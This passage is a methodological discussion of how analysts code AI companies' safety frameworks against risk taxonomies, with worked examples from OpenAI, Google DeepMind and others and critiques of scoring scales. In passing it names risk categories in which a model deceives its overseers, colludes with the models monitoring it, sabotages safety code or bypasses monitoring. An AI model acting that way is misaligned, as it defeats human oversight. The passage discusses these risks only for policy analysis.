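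Adding a subdomain for multi-agent risks lowers the score of any framework that doesn't mention them. A framework that covers five subdomains drops from 5/23 (21.7%) to 5/24 (20.8%), even if its text hasn't changed. The difference is small for one framework, but an analyst who compares an old average with a new one could mistake it for a decline in coverage. The old matrix has no codes for multi-agent risks, so a proper comparison would require either rereading the earlier frameworks to code them or leaving the new subdomain out of both calculations.

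Changes between editions of the International AI Safety Report matter more. A framework with nothing on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment has four omissions when coded against the 2025 edition's topics, but none of those four count as omissions under the 2026 edition. If a study names the report without the edition, readers can't tell whether a framework improved or the list got shorter.

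A fixed list can also become outdated. Multi-agent risks were worth adding because companies had begun to run AI systems that act together, and an analyst who kept the 2024 list for consistency would miss these risks. One option is to code against both versions during a changeover, which in this case adds only one row per framework.

### The 34% figure

The best-known coverage figure from the MIT project is 34%. In August 2024, FM Magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that companies were on average overlooking nearly two-thirds of the risk subdomains, although the MIT study had not measured companies.

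Slattery and colleagues calculated the 34% figure from their 43 source documents, which were academic papers, preprints and reports that classify AI risks. They excluded documents about how an organisation should assess risks, and none of the 43 was a company's safety framework. They also noted that few documents came from the most influential AI companies, with Google DeepMind a notable exception. The figure therefore measures how much of the combined list an average published taxonomy contained, not what companies did about the risks or wrote in their policies.

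The paper's wording adds a smaller puzzle. It gives the average as "7 out of 23 (34%)", but seven out of 23 is 30%. The table of individual documents explains the difference. Seven is the median, and 34% comes from the mean. Two of the 43 documents contained no risks that fitted the taxonomy, so the team left them out. The other 41 covered 319 subdomains between them, counting a subdomain once for each document that mentioned it:

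$$\frac{319}{41 \times 23} \approx 33.8\%$$

Counting the two excluded documents as zeros would lower the result to 32.3%.

The subject shifted gradually from taxonomies to companies. The press release from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) described gaps in "our understanding" and in "existing AI risk frameworks". In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Peter Slattery referred to "the average framework". There, "framework" meant a published classification of risks, but a reader could easily take it to mean a company's policy. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* described the documents as "adoption frameworks" meant to encourage safe use of the technology. FM Magazine changed the gaps in "our understanding" to gaps in companies' understanding, although later in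 the article it correctly attributed the 34% to the average AI risk framework.

The figure is also a weak criticism of the taxonomies. The team made its list by pooling risks from all of them, so a typical document was almost certain to contain only part of the list. More varied documents make the pooled list longer and the average coverage lower. Some of the papers covered only one or two domains, but in greater depth. Slattery makes a stronger point in warning that someone who reads only one or two taxonomies may think they have seen the full range of risks.

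The 34% figure does not describe safety frameworks, and it might well be too high for them. A framework limited to the EU's four specified risks could have scored at most 5/23, or about 22%, on the 2024 version of the list. ITPro reported that the researchers planned to ask experts to rank the risks, and then apply the results to AI developers' public documents.

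## Matching framework text to risk categories

After collecting documents and listing risks, analysts need to decide which passages belong under which category. Keyword searches alone aren't enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a paragraph that discusses persuasion only to explain why the company was removing persuasion from the framework. The same paragraph mentions "preventing bias in our products", so a search for "bias" would also match it, although bias isn't among the risks the framework tracks or plans to research.

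### From passage to code

Matching usually takes five steps:

1. Divide the document into units, such as sentences or sections.
2. Search the units for passages that might concern each risk.
3. Compare each passage with the category's full definition, and not just its title.
4. Record the exact words, where they appear and why they match.
5. Assign the code.

The codebook for AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, shows how the second and third steps differ. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes 77 codes, most with a detailed definition and some with sample text and keywords. The keywords for the bias code include "fairness" and "unequal". Coders can use them to find passages, but they decide whether a passage counts by using the definition, which requires the document to govern undesirable biases in the outputs of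 AI systems.

AGORA's coders also consider only operative text, meaning text with a practical effect, which excludes explanatory preambles and tables of contents. Under this rule, OpenAI's paragraph on persuasion gets no credit for naming the risk. But the paragraph points to another OpenAI policy, which prohibits using the company's products to manipulate political views, so a codebook with a code for risks assigned elsewhere could apply that code here.

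Readers can't check the result without the fourth step, which is easy to skip. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis of 21 AI policies and laws, publishes the excerpts and reasoning behind its scores alongside the matrix.

### Choosing the unit of text

A single sentence is usually too little text to match to a risk category. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for Critical models, and the same wording appears under biological and chemical weapons and under AI self-improvement. A coder who sees only that sentence can't tell which risk it concerns.

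Whole documents are too large to code as single units. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that when coders assigned codes to whole AGORA documents, it wasn't always clear which parts justified which codes. Coders now code most of the archive's documents in segments, which often follow the documents' own sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. They read each segment on its own, without following cross-references. That rule wouldn't suit OpenAI's table of thresholds, because the entry for biological weapons requires safeguards against misuse and refers to an appendix for examples of them.

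A third option is to use the company's own risk categories as units, but companies regroup these between versions. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It said it grouped risks this way partly for "operational efficiencies". Tests for deception belonged to persuasion, while automated AI research and self-replication belonged to autonomy. The 2025 version has three tracked categories and five research categories. Although OpenAI removed persuasion, the total doubled from four to eight, mostly because it split autonomy and CBRN threats into narrower categories.

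A section or table row, read together with anything it refers to, is usually the best unit to code. It keeps a safeguard with the risk it addresses and is still short enough to quote.

### OpenAI's framework against the MIT list

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) matched the April 2025 framework to the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They did this to find out which risks OpenAI had prioritised for evaluation and how far the document committed the company to acting on them.

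The codes come from affordance theory, which began in ecological psychology and deals with what an object makes possible for its users. They are based on a version with six verbs: request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest, because the user can't get around them. For example, a turnstile "demands" a ticket, whereas a sign beside an open gate only "requests" one.

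The table shows how Coggins and colleagues coded the 24 subdomains.

| MIT subdomain | Code | Basis in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Requests some evaluation | Tracked categories for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Requests some evaluation | AI self-improvement that could outpace oversight |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Requests some evaluation | AI self-improvement |
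| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Requests some research | Clause on responding to rivals' releases |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Requests some research | No passage cited for this cell |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Requests some research | No passage cited for this cell |
| The other 18 subdomains | Allows evaluation | Not prioritised |

The eighteen include every subdomain on discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction. They also include disinformation campaigns, fraud, inequality, environmental harm, transparency, AI welfare and multi-agent risks.

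"Allows evaluation" means only that the framework doesn't stop OpenAI from evaluating the risk. A framework with no text at all would receive this code for all 24 subdomains. The code therefore groups risks the framework never mentions with risks OpenAI handles elsewhere. For example, Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucinations and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), none of which the framework prioritises.

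No subdomain received "demands", although some of OpenAI's wording is firm. Under the framework, every covered model undergoes a set of automated tests before release. Coggins and colleagues withheld "demands" because OpenAI's leadership can act without its safety advisers and because the framework is materially a PDF file. This is a fair point about enforcement, but it means that no voluntary policy could earn "demands", however it was worded. The code therefore can't distinguish a company that promises to run a test from one that says it might.

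On release decisions, the study concludes that the framework "allows" OpenAI's chief executive to override safety recommendations, which the text supports. Its conclusion that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm is harder to accept. The 2023 version permitted OpenAI to release models rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI dropped the label in the 2025 version, explaining that it had played no operational role. The 2025 version requires no extra safeguards below the High threshold, which allows OpenAI to release such models but doesn't encourage it to.

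The debatable matches probably arose because the MIT categories overlap and because Slattery and colleagues designed them to sort risks from other taxonomies, not to measure company policies. Unfamiliarity with the categories is an unlikely explanation, since Alexander Saeri co-authored both this study and the MIT taxonomy.

### When text covers only part of a category

Subdomain 4.2 includes biological, chemical and cyber risks, along with several other kinds of weapon. OpenAI's treatment of these varies a good deal.

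| Risk within subdomain 4.2 | Treatment in OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Thresholds and evaluation |
| Biological weapons | Thresholds and evaluation |
| Chemical weapons | Thresholds, with biological tests as the indicator |
| Nuclear weapons | Research category |
| Radiological weapons | Research category |
| High-yield explosives | Not prioritised |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Not prioritised |

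The cell is full if evaluating any one of the seven weapons is enough, but empty if the framework has to evaluate all seven. Coggins and colleagues took a middle course, writing "some evaluation" and listing the missing weapons in an endnote.

Requiring all seven weapons would be too strict. The MIT definition gives them only as examples, and it would be odd to record nothing for a company that says it will halt development over biological weapons. But accepting any one example can overstate coverage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few frameworks address child sexual exploitation. A policy on this alone would count as covering subdomain 1.2, "exposure to toxic content", which also includes hate speech, extremism and profanity.

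A good codebook has a separate code for partial matches and requires the coder to list what is missing. The analyst can then report the number of covered categories with and without the partial ones. The coder should also judge each framework against the whole category. If one company gets a partial code for omitting nuclear weapons, another company with the same omission should too, even if its section on cyberattacks is longer.

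Giving each weapon its own row would still leave some partial matches. OpenAI states in a footnote that biological tests will serve as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, so a coder with a row for chemical weapons would have to decide whether a biological test counts as an evaluation of chemical risk. The framework also mentions tests of whether models refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, which raises a similar problem for nuclear weapons. A coder could reasonably count these tests as some evaluation, although they test a safeguard and not what the model can do.

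### When one passage fits several categories

OpenAI's three tracked categories fill three cells in the Coggins table. The cybersecurity category and the biological and chemical weapons category both fill 4.2, and AI self-improvement fills 6.5 and 7.2.

This is inconsistent, because the definition of 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", includes weapons development and cyber-offence as well as AI development. If self-improvement can count twice, biological weapons and cyberattacks should count under 7.2 as well as 4.2. Counting them twice wouldn't change the number of filled cells here, because self-improvement already fills 7.2. It would change the number for a company that tracks biological weapons but not self-improvement.

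Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to its single most relevant subdomain to avoid double counting, though they acknowledge that many risks span several. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could belong under either misinformation or malicious use. Assigning one category per risk makes sense in a database, where double counting would inflate the totals. In a coverage matrix, it can create false gaps, because a passage assigned to subdomain 4.2 can't also count towards 7.2, even if it meets both definitions.

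Allowing multiple matches can also overstate coverage. One of OpenAI's research categories, "Undermining Safeguards", covers a model that deceives its overseers, colludes with the models monitoring it or sabotages safety code. It fits 7.1 because the model is acting against its designers' goals, and 7.2 because that definition includes deception. It could also fit 7.6, on multi-agent risks, because that definition mentions collusion. Coggins and colleagues gave 7.6 only "allows evaluation", although collusion between two models is close to what the definition describes. A coder who accepts all three matches would fill three cells from one table row.

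The best rule is probably to permit several matches but require separate evidence for each. For "Undermining Safeguards", the coder would quote the words about collusion for 7.6 and the words about deception for 7.2. A second match doesn't count if its only justification is that the two categories are related. The coder should also mark one match as primary, so that readers can see how many cells depend entirely on secondary matches. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classified safety measures in a similar way. AI assistants were prompted for a best-fit category, a justification and any secondary categories, and a team member reviewed every classification.

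### Separating causes from harms

The case for coding self-improvement as governance failure depends on one phrase in OpenAI's warning that very rapid AI research could create new risks "to the point where our current oversight practices are insufficient". Its wording is close to that of the MIT definition of governance failure, which includes "oversight mechanisms" that fail to keep pace with AI development.

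However, "our" refers to OpenAI's own oversight, whereas the MIT definition is mainly about regulation and public institutions. The phrase also appears in the column describing the harm that might follow, so weakened oversight is listed as a possible consequence. OpenAI proposes to evaluate whether a model can automate AI research, but not whether anyone's oversight is adequate, so the framework doesn't evaluate governance failure.

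Coggins and colleagues didn't match cybersecurity to governance failure. If a consequence were enough for a match, cybersecurity would belong there too, because OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks.

Governance failure seems to be an easy category to over-apply. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents from AGORA, governance failure came out as one of the most frequently covered risks. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* rejects that result because the model hadn't understood the category well enough. Elsewhere, the initiative warns that the ratings gave too much credit to documents containing governance-related language. Safety frameworks are full of such language because most of them describe committees and approval processes, but describing these doesn't necessarily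 address the risk that governance will fail.

The match between OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause and competitive dynamics has a different problem. Under the clause, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm the release, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly announce the adjustment. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's.

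The clause is about competition between developers, but it isn't a research programme. Coggins and colleagues code it as "requests some research" in their table, then say in an endnote that it "encourages" greater tolerance of dangerous releases. "Allows" would be closer to the wording, which is only that OpenAI "could adjust". The clause may also make the risk worse, because it lets the company lower its standards when a rival does, though the conditions are meant to prevent a race to the bottom. A codebook should distinguish between a passage meant to reduce a risk and one that only describes how the company would respond to it. This clause has some of each, and the coder should record both.

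These disputes arise partly because the MIT list mixes causes, such as competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, with harms, such as environmental harm and inequality. OpenAI's table has one column for capabilities and another for the harms they could lead to, so a single row can match one MIT category by its capability and another by its harm. AGORA partly avoids this problem by coding "risk factors", such as insecurity or bias, separately from harms, such as injury or financial loss.

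An analyst using a list that mixes causes and harms can adopt a simpler rule, in which the codebook states for each category whether a match must concern the cause, the harm or either. The analyst then codes a category for evaluation or safeguards only if the text applies them to that cause or harm. Under this rule, self-improvement would count as an evaluated risk under 7.2 but at most as a mention under 6.5.

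### Deciding what a framework implies

Frameworks often address a risk without using the taxonomy's name for it. The MIT subdomain on AI system security (2.2) covers weaknesses that could allow unauthorised access or make a system produce unsafe outputs. OpenAI requires security controls for models that reach its High threshold, and its example safeguards include making models resistant to jailbreaks. Coggins and colleagues nevertheless code 2.2 as "allows evaluation". This is defensible for their question, since OpenAI doesn't track system security as a dangerous capability. But someone who used their table to measure coverage more broadly would wrongly conclude that the framework doesn't address security.

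The code for 7.1, on AI pursuing its own goals, may be too low for the same reason. The table records "some research", but OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its designers' intentions) for large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High cybersecurity threshold. A single code for evaluation can't show that a risk has safeguards but no dedicated test.

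Coders can mistake similar wording for coverage. Subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", is about systems that fail to perform reliably. OpenAI uses "robustness" for a model's ability to resist malicious users, which fits subdomain 2.2 better. Coggins and colleagues don't quote a passage for the research code for 7.3, so it is impossible to tell whether this use of the word explains it.

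General safeguards are harder to assign. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen documents that propose ways of reducing AI risks. Seven explicitly linked their measures to particular risks, two did so indirectly by mentioning a risk in the description of a measure, and four made no link. A framework's promise to protect whistleblowers could help with almost any risk, but crediting it in all 24 subdomains would make the matrix useless.

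AGORA's rule is to count what a document explicitly states or "clearly and directly implies". For safety frameworks, this could mean that a measure counts towards a risk category only if the coder can complete the sentence "this measure reduces this risk by..." using only the framework and the category's definition. Security controls reduce unauthorised access by protecting the model, so they would count for category 2.2. Halting development might save electricity, but nothing in OpenAI's framework connects the two, so it wouldn't count for environmental harm.

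When a case is still doubtful, *Most AI governance doesn't govern* deliberately gives it the lower score, so that errors undercount coverage rather than overcount it. This makes a finding that a risk is covered easier to defend, but a finding that it is neglected weaker. An analyst who wants to claim that companies ignore a risk should check whether the claim still holds when doubtful cases get the higher score.

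### Finer and coarser lists

The table below uses the Coggins codes to count the risk categories for which OpenAI's framework requests at least some evaluation. The coarsest count uses the seven MIT domains, and the finest splits subdomain 4.2 into the seven risks listed earlier. The last column leaves out the doubtful match with governance failure.

| Reference list | Rows | Rows with some evaluation | Without governance failure |
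|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domains | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| MIT subdomains | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| Subdomains, with 4.2 split into seven | 30 | 5 | 4 |

On the list with the broadest categories, OpenAI's framework appears to evaluate socioeconomic and environmental harm. This result depends entirely on coding self-improvement as governance failure, because the framework evaluates none of the domain's other five subdomains. Merging categories makes a doubtful match matter more, since readers can no longer see how narrow the evidence was.

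Broad categories are quicker to code and leave fewer boundaries to argue about, but they also group together text that has little in common. Saeri and colleagues sorted 831 safety measures into 23 subcategories, and two of these, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", each accounted for about 15%. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, measures that could count as risk management ranged from formal hazard analysis to checks on software purchases. The Initiative is considering splitting both subcategories and acknowledges that its choice of boundaries affects how common each type of measure appears.

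A finer list can show that OpenAI tests for biological weapons but only plans research on nuclear ones. It also requires more work and more borderline decisions. Coding twelve frameworks against 24 rows produces 288 cells, while 30 rows produce 360. Some of the new rows will also share evidence. For example, OpenAI has one research category for nuclear and radiological risks, so a single passage would fill two rows.

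The analyst may also need to adjust the weights, since 4.2 would now have seven rows and discrimination only three. Even a fine-grained list will leave some text without a category. Sixteen of the 831 safety measures, for example, didn't fit anywhere in Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy. A coder should keep a separate record of such passages, because they may point to risks missing from the list.

When time permits, coding at the finer level and combining the rows afterwards is better. An analyst can merge separate codes for biological and nuclear weapons in a few minutes, but splitting a combined code means going back to every framework.

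## Scoring depth, from mention to thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

After matching a passage to a risk, a coder has to decide how to score the passage. Stelling and colleagues and METR both read the twelve frameworks that companies had published by the end of 2025. METR checked each framework for nine elements and found 89 of the 108 possible entries (82%), whereas Stelling and colleagues' median score was 18%. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues scored how thoroughly the framework dealt with it.

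### Presence or absence

The simplest scale has two values, present and absent. METR's nine elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, testing that brings out a model's full capabilities, a timetable for evaluations, accountability, and a process for updating the policy. All twelve frameworks have accountability measures and an update process. Nine have a timetable for evaluations, and nine have conditions for halting deployment.

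Six frameworks contain all nine elements on METR's checklist: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues scored the same six between 18% (Microsoft) and 34% (Anthropic), so the checklist doesn't capture the differences between the fuller frameworks. It is better at identifying sparse ones. Cohere's framework has four of the nine elements, and Cohere also came last in Stelling and colleagues' study.

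A yes-or-no score also depends heavily on how the coder defines the element. METR lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the companies with a timetable for evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues gave all three 0% for evaluation frequency. METR accepts a statement of when tests happen, such as before deployment, while Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to repeat the tests both at fixed intervals and as training compute grows. Similarly, METR credits xAI with security for model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% because its framework mentions only "appropriate information security standards" and doesn't describe them.

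METR's checklist is also limited as a tool for studying coverage because it applies to whole documents rather than to individual risks. A separate METR table shows that NVIDIA's framework lists persuasion and manipulation as a risk, and the checklist shows that NVIDIA has deployment safeguards but no capability thresholds. Neither table shows whether any of those safeguards apply to manipulation.

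### A scale from silence to enforcement

The analysis of 21 AI policies and laws that gave doubtful cases the lower score, published in April 2026, codes each document separately for 29 risks. It uses four levels:

| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the risk |
| 1 | A mention in a preamble or statement of principles, with nothing operative |
| 2 | Specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices |
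| 3 | Specific provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies |

The 609 cells average 0.64 out of 3. When the analyst grouped the 29 risks into eight domains, 58% of the resulting cells scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Alignment and control had the highest domain average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

This scale separates documents that only mention a risk from documents that include measures against it well, but it makes few distinctions among the latter. Level 2 covers both binding requirements and recommended practices, and the analyst concedes that a well-drafted provision and a poorly drafted one can get the same score. A company that publishes only a safeguard against cyberattacks would get a 2, the same score as a company that also publishes a threshold and an evaluation.

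### Letter grades and percentages

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a more detailed approach when only four companies had published frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete. Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, three concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and two whether outsiders can check. Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. The paper's only grades are for five sample frameworks, to show how the rubric works.

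The grades can be hard to apply because each combines three judgments: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. For a C, the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, has notable room for improvement and shows effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes". It isn't clear how to grade a small company whose models pose little danger if its framework leaves a lot of room for improvement but its effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues themselves warn that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart.

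Stelling and colleagues broke the task into much smaller pieces. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, most of them with a checklist of what to look for, using seven levels:

| Score | How the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with a structured approach but important gaps |
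| 75% | Well addressed, with substantial detail and minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed comprehensively, including unusual cases |
| 100% | Addressed to the highest possible standard |

Stelling and colleagues spaced the levels more closely at the ends of the scale because they thought that distinguishing silence from a bare mention required more precision than distinguishing one middling treatment from another. This spacing also affects the totals, because moving from silence to a bare mention adds 10 points to a criterion's score, while moving from sparse detail to a structured approach adds 25.

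The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, with median scores of 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing and evaluating them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance. No company reached 50% in any group. Scores differ more within the groups than between them. The table gives medians, calculated from the published scores, for some of the criteria closest to thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.

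| What the framework specifies | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds described in words | 25% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta) |
| Thresholds expressed in numbers | 10% | 25% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Magic) |
| Tests as thorough as a real attacker's efforts | 37.5% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| How often the company repeats its tests | 5% | 100% (Anthropic) |
| Security measures for model weights | 37.5% | 90% (Amazon) |
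| Safeguards against misuse | 25% | 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Google DeepMind) |
| Safeguards against loss of control (three criteria combined) | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |

Anthropic scored 100% for repeating its tests, the only perfect score in the study. OpenAI scored highest for the thoroughness of its tests but got 0% for repeating them. A single score for "evaluations" would put both companies somewhere in the middle without showing what each one left out.

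The low scores for thresholds are mostly due to vague terms. Many companies, for instance, say they will act when a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", without saying how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is one of the few exceptions. A model can meet it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The safeguards are even vaguer than the thresholds, and none of the twelve frameworks sets a measurable standard for them, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

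These percentages measure the quality of a company's documented risk management in general, and the number of risks it covers has little influence on the total. The criterion for covering risks from the literature makes up half of a subgroup, which makes up 40% of the risk identification group, which makes up a quarter of the total:

$$0.50 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 5\%$$

A company that raised its coverage score from 25% to 75% would therefore gain only 2.5 points overall. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that its framework covers 34% of anything.

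### Coding a profile for each risk

The coder can record a profile for each risk instead of a single score, noting separately whether the framework has a threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard. Three yes-or-no answers give $2^3 = 8$ possible profiles.

A ladder can't represent all eight profiles. Suppose a codebook gives a framework 0 for not addressing the risk, 1 for naming it, 2 for adding a threshold, 3 for adding an evaluation and 4 for adding a safeguard. This works only if companies add the parts in that order, because the ladder can represent only four profiles: none of the parts, a threshold alone, a threshold with an evaluation, and all three. A framework with a safeguard but no threshold scores 1, the same as one that only names the risk. The crude codebook used earlier for Alder, Birch and Cedar is worse, since it gives seven of the eight profiles the same code.

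Harmful manipulation is an example of how the methods apply to real text. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. The company labels the threshold exploratory. It also assigns the risk a fairly low level of security for model weights, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. To score evaluation, the coder has to rely on the framework's general early warning tests, which apply to all its misuse thresholds.

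OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and has no threshold, evaluation or safeguard for manipulation, so its profile is "no" on all three. On the four-level scale, the paragraph explaining the removal scores 0 if the coder ignores text without practical effect, and 1 if the coder counts any acknowledgement. A 1 seems generous, because the paragraph says that OpenAI has stopped tracking the risk.

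The ladder and the profile both show that Google DeepMind's framework deals with manipulation and OpenAI's doesn't. They give different results for nuclear weapons. OpenAI set no threshold for these, saying that the subject couldn't be fully studied outside a classified setting. But it has safeguards that stop models from helping to build them, and it tests whether the models refuse.

| Framework and risk | Threshold | Evaluation | Safeguard | Four-level scale | Ladder |
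|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0, manipulation | Yes, exploratory | General | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI 2, manipulation | No | No | No | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, nuclear weapons | Yes | General | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI 2, nuclear weapons | No | Of the safeguard only | Yes | 2 | 1 |

The four-level scale gives the two companies the same score for nuclear weapons, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI's framework has no threshold for them. The ladder lowers OpenAI to the level of a bare mention, even though its framework includes safeguards. A reader who sees only the score from either method will misunderstand what OpenAI's framework contains.

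A safeguard without a threshold is also probably not always worse than a threshold without a safeguard. OpenAI's refusals on nuclear weapons apply to its models whatever their capabilities, so the company doesn't need to detect a dangerous model before the refusals take effect. But its framework doesn't set a point at which OpenAI would add stronger measures or stop. Google DeepMind's framework has the reverse gap for models that might undermine human control. It defines two levels of the relevant reasoning ability, but for the higher one the company was still "actively researching approaches". Analysts could reasonably disagree about which gap matters more, and a profile lets them see both.

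Profiles need three answers for each cell, so coding twelve frameworks against 24 risks takes 864 codes instead of 288. Plain yes-or-no answers also share a weakness with METR's checklist, where a token sentence counts as much as three pages of detail. Allowing a third answer, "general", for evaluations and safeguards that aren't tied to a particular risk would help, as it does for the two Google DeepMind rows above. An analyst who records profiles can still calculate a single score later, whereas recording only the score loses the separate answers.

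### Wording that leaves the company a choice

Companies often write that they "may consider" a measure or will take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues score such wording lower than a firm commitment because frameworks are supposed to specify, before a danger arises, what a company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan. If a company only promises to consider a measure, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

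Scoring the wording also shows when a company weakens or drops a commitment. In the February 2025 version of its framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it had changed this to "we may notify". The same revision removed a commitment to have external testers examine its safeguards. Google DeepMind made a smaller change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It first wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated through red-teaming", then changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". On a scale that recorded only whether a topic was present, xAI's score for notifying and Google DeepMind's score for updating would not have changed.

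There are also good arguments against the penalty. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a company that writes down a rigid rule may have to choose between breaking it and following it when it is wrong. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, a company that must stop work if a test result crosses a threshold has a reason to read an ambiguous result as falling below it.

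A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. If so, marking down cautious wording would most penalize the companies that expect to have to keep their promises.

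Outside audits partly get around this problem, because an auditor can check what a company does even if its public commitments are loose. SaferAI's scoring gives credit for outside verification on some criteria. For safeguards, a high score for the verification process can replace the combined score for describing the measures and proving that they work.

It is less clear how many marks a framework should lose for leaving the company discretion. Stelling and colleagues set no fixed deduction, and their results are hard to reconcile. On halting development, xAI scored 50% with a statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI also scored 50%, with a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level. Meta received the same score, although Stelling and colleagues describe it as clearly committing to stop if its safeguards fail. OpenAI lost marks for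 not addressing the withdrawal of models already in use, and Meta for a threshold that depends on its model being uniquely dangerous. These criticisms are fair, but the combined score hides whether a company has committed to stopping or only said that it might.

Counting the word "may" wouldn't solve this, because it does several jobs:

- Google DeepMind's thresholds mark the point at which models "may pose heightened risk", which expresses uncertainty about the world.
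- Anthropic's staff "may anonymously notify" an executive about breaches of the policy, which gives employees a right.
- OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision", which gives power to the people overseeing management.

None of these weakens a commitment, and the passages about Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's board each scored 90%. Conversely, a commitment can use a firm verb but set a vague standard. OpenAI writes that models at the High level "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it doesn't define sufficient security for model weights and scored 10% on that criterion.

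A coder can deal with most of this by recording the strength of the commitment in a separate column: required, required under a stated condition, or left to the company. To choose between these, the coder asks whether the company's management could decline to act without departing from the text. Coggins and colleagues' codes, such as "requests" and "demands", partly measured this strength, but they also depended on whether anyone could enforce the document.

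### Whether a voluntary document can reach the top level

On the scale from 0 to 3, a 3 requires provisions backed by some form of enforcement. The analyst reports that no company framework or other voluntary document scored a 3 for any risk, and that almost all of the few 3s went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

The published definition of enforcement includes audits and oversight bodies as well as legal penalties. Some company frameworks have such measures. For example, G42 commits to annual external audits, and OpenAI's board has a committee that can review safety decisions. A coder could therefore give provisions backed by these measures a 3. If enforcement meant only legal penalties, no company's framework could score above 2, because companies can't write laws, and readers could learn nothing about the companies from the absence of 3s.

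The published averages suggest that this may have happened. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, and Google DeepMind's framework matched it. An ordinary average of whole-number scores can't exceed 2 unless at least one of them is a 3. Scores of 2, 2 and 3, for example, give

$$\frac{2 + 2 + 3}{3} \approx 2.3$$

So either some company frameworks did score a 3, or the analyst calculated the averages another way. Someone should check the individual cells before anyone relies on the conclusion that company frameworks have no enforcement.

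Enforcement can also change while the text stays the same. California's Senate Bill 53 made some companies' frameworks enforceable on 1 January 2026, so an unchanged commitment could score 2 in December and 3 in January. The change in enforcement matters to anyone assessing regulation, but the higher score would look like an improvement in the framework.

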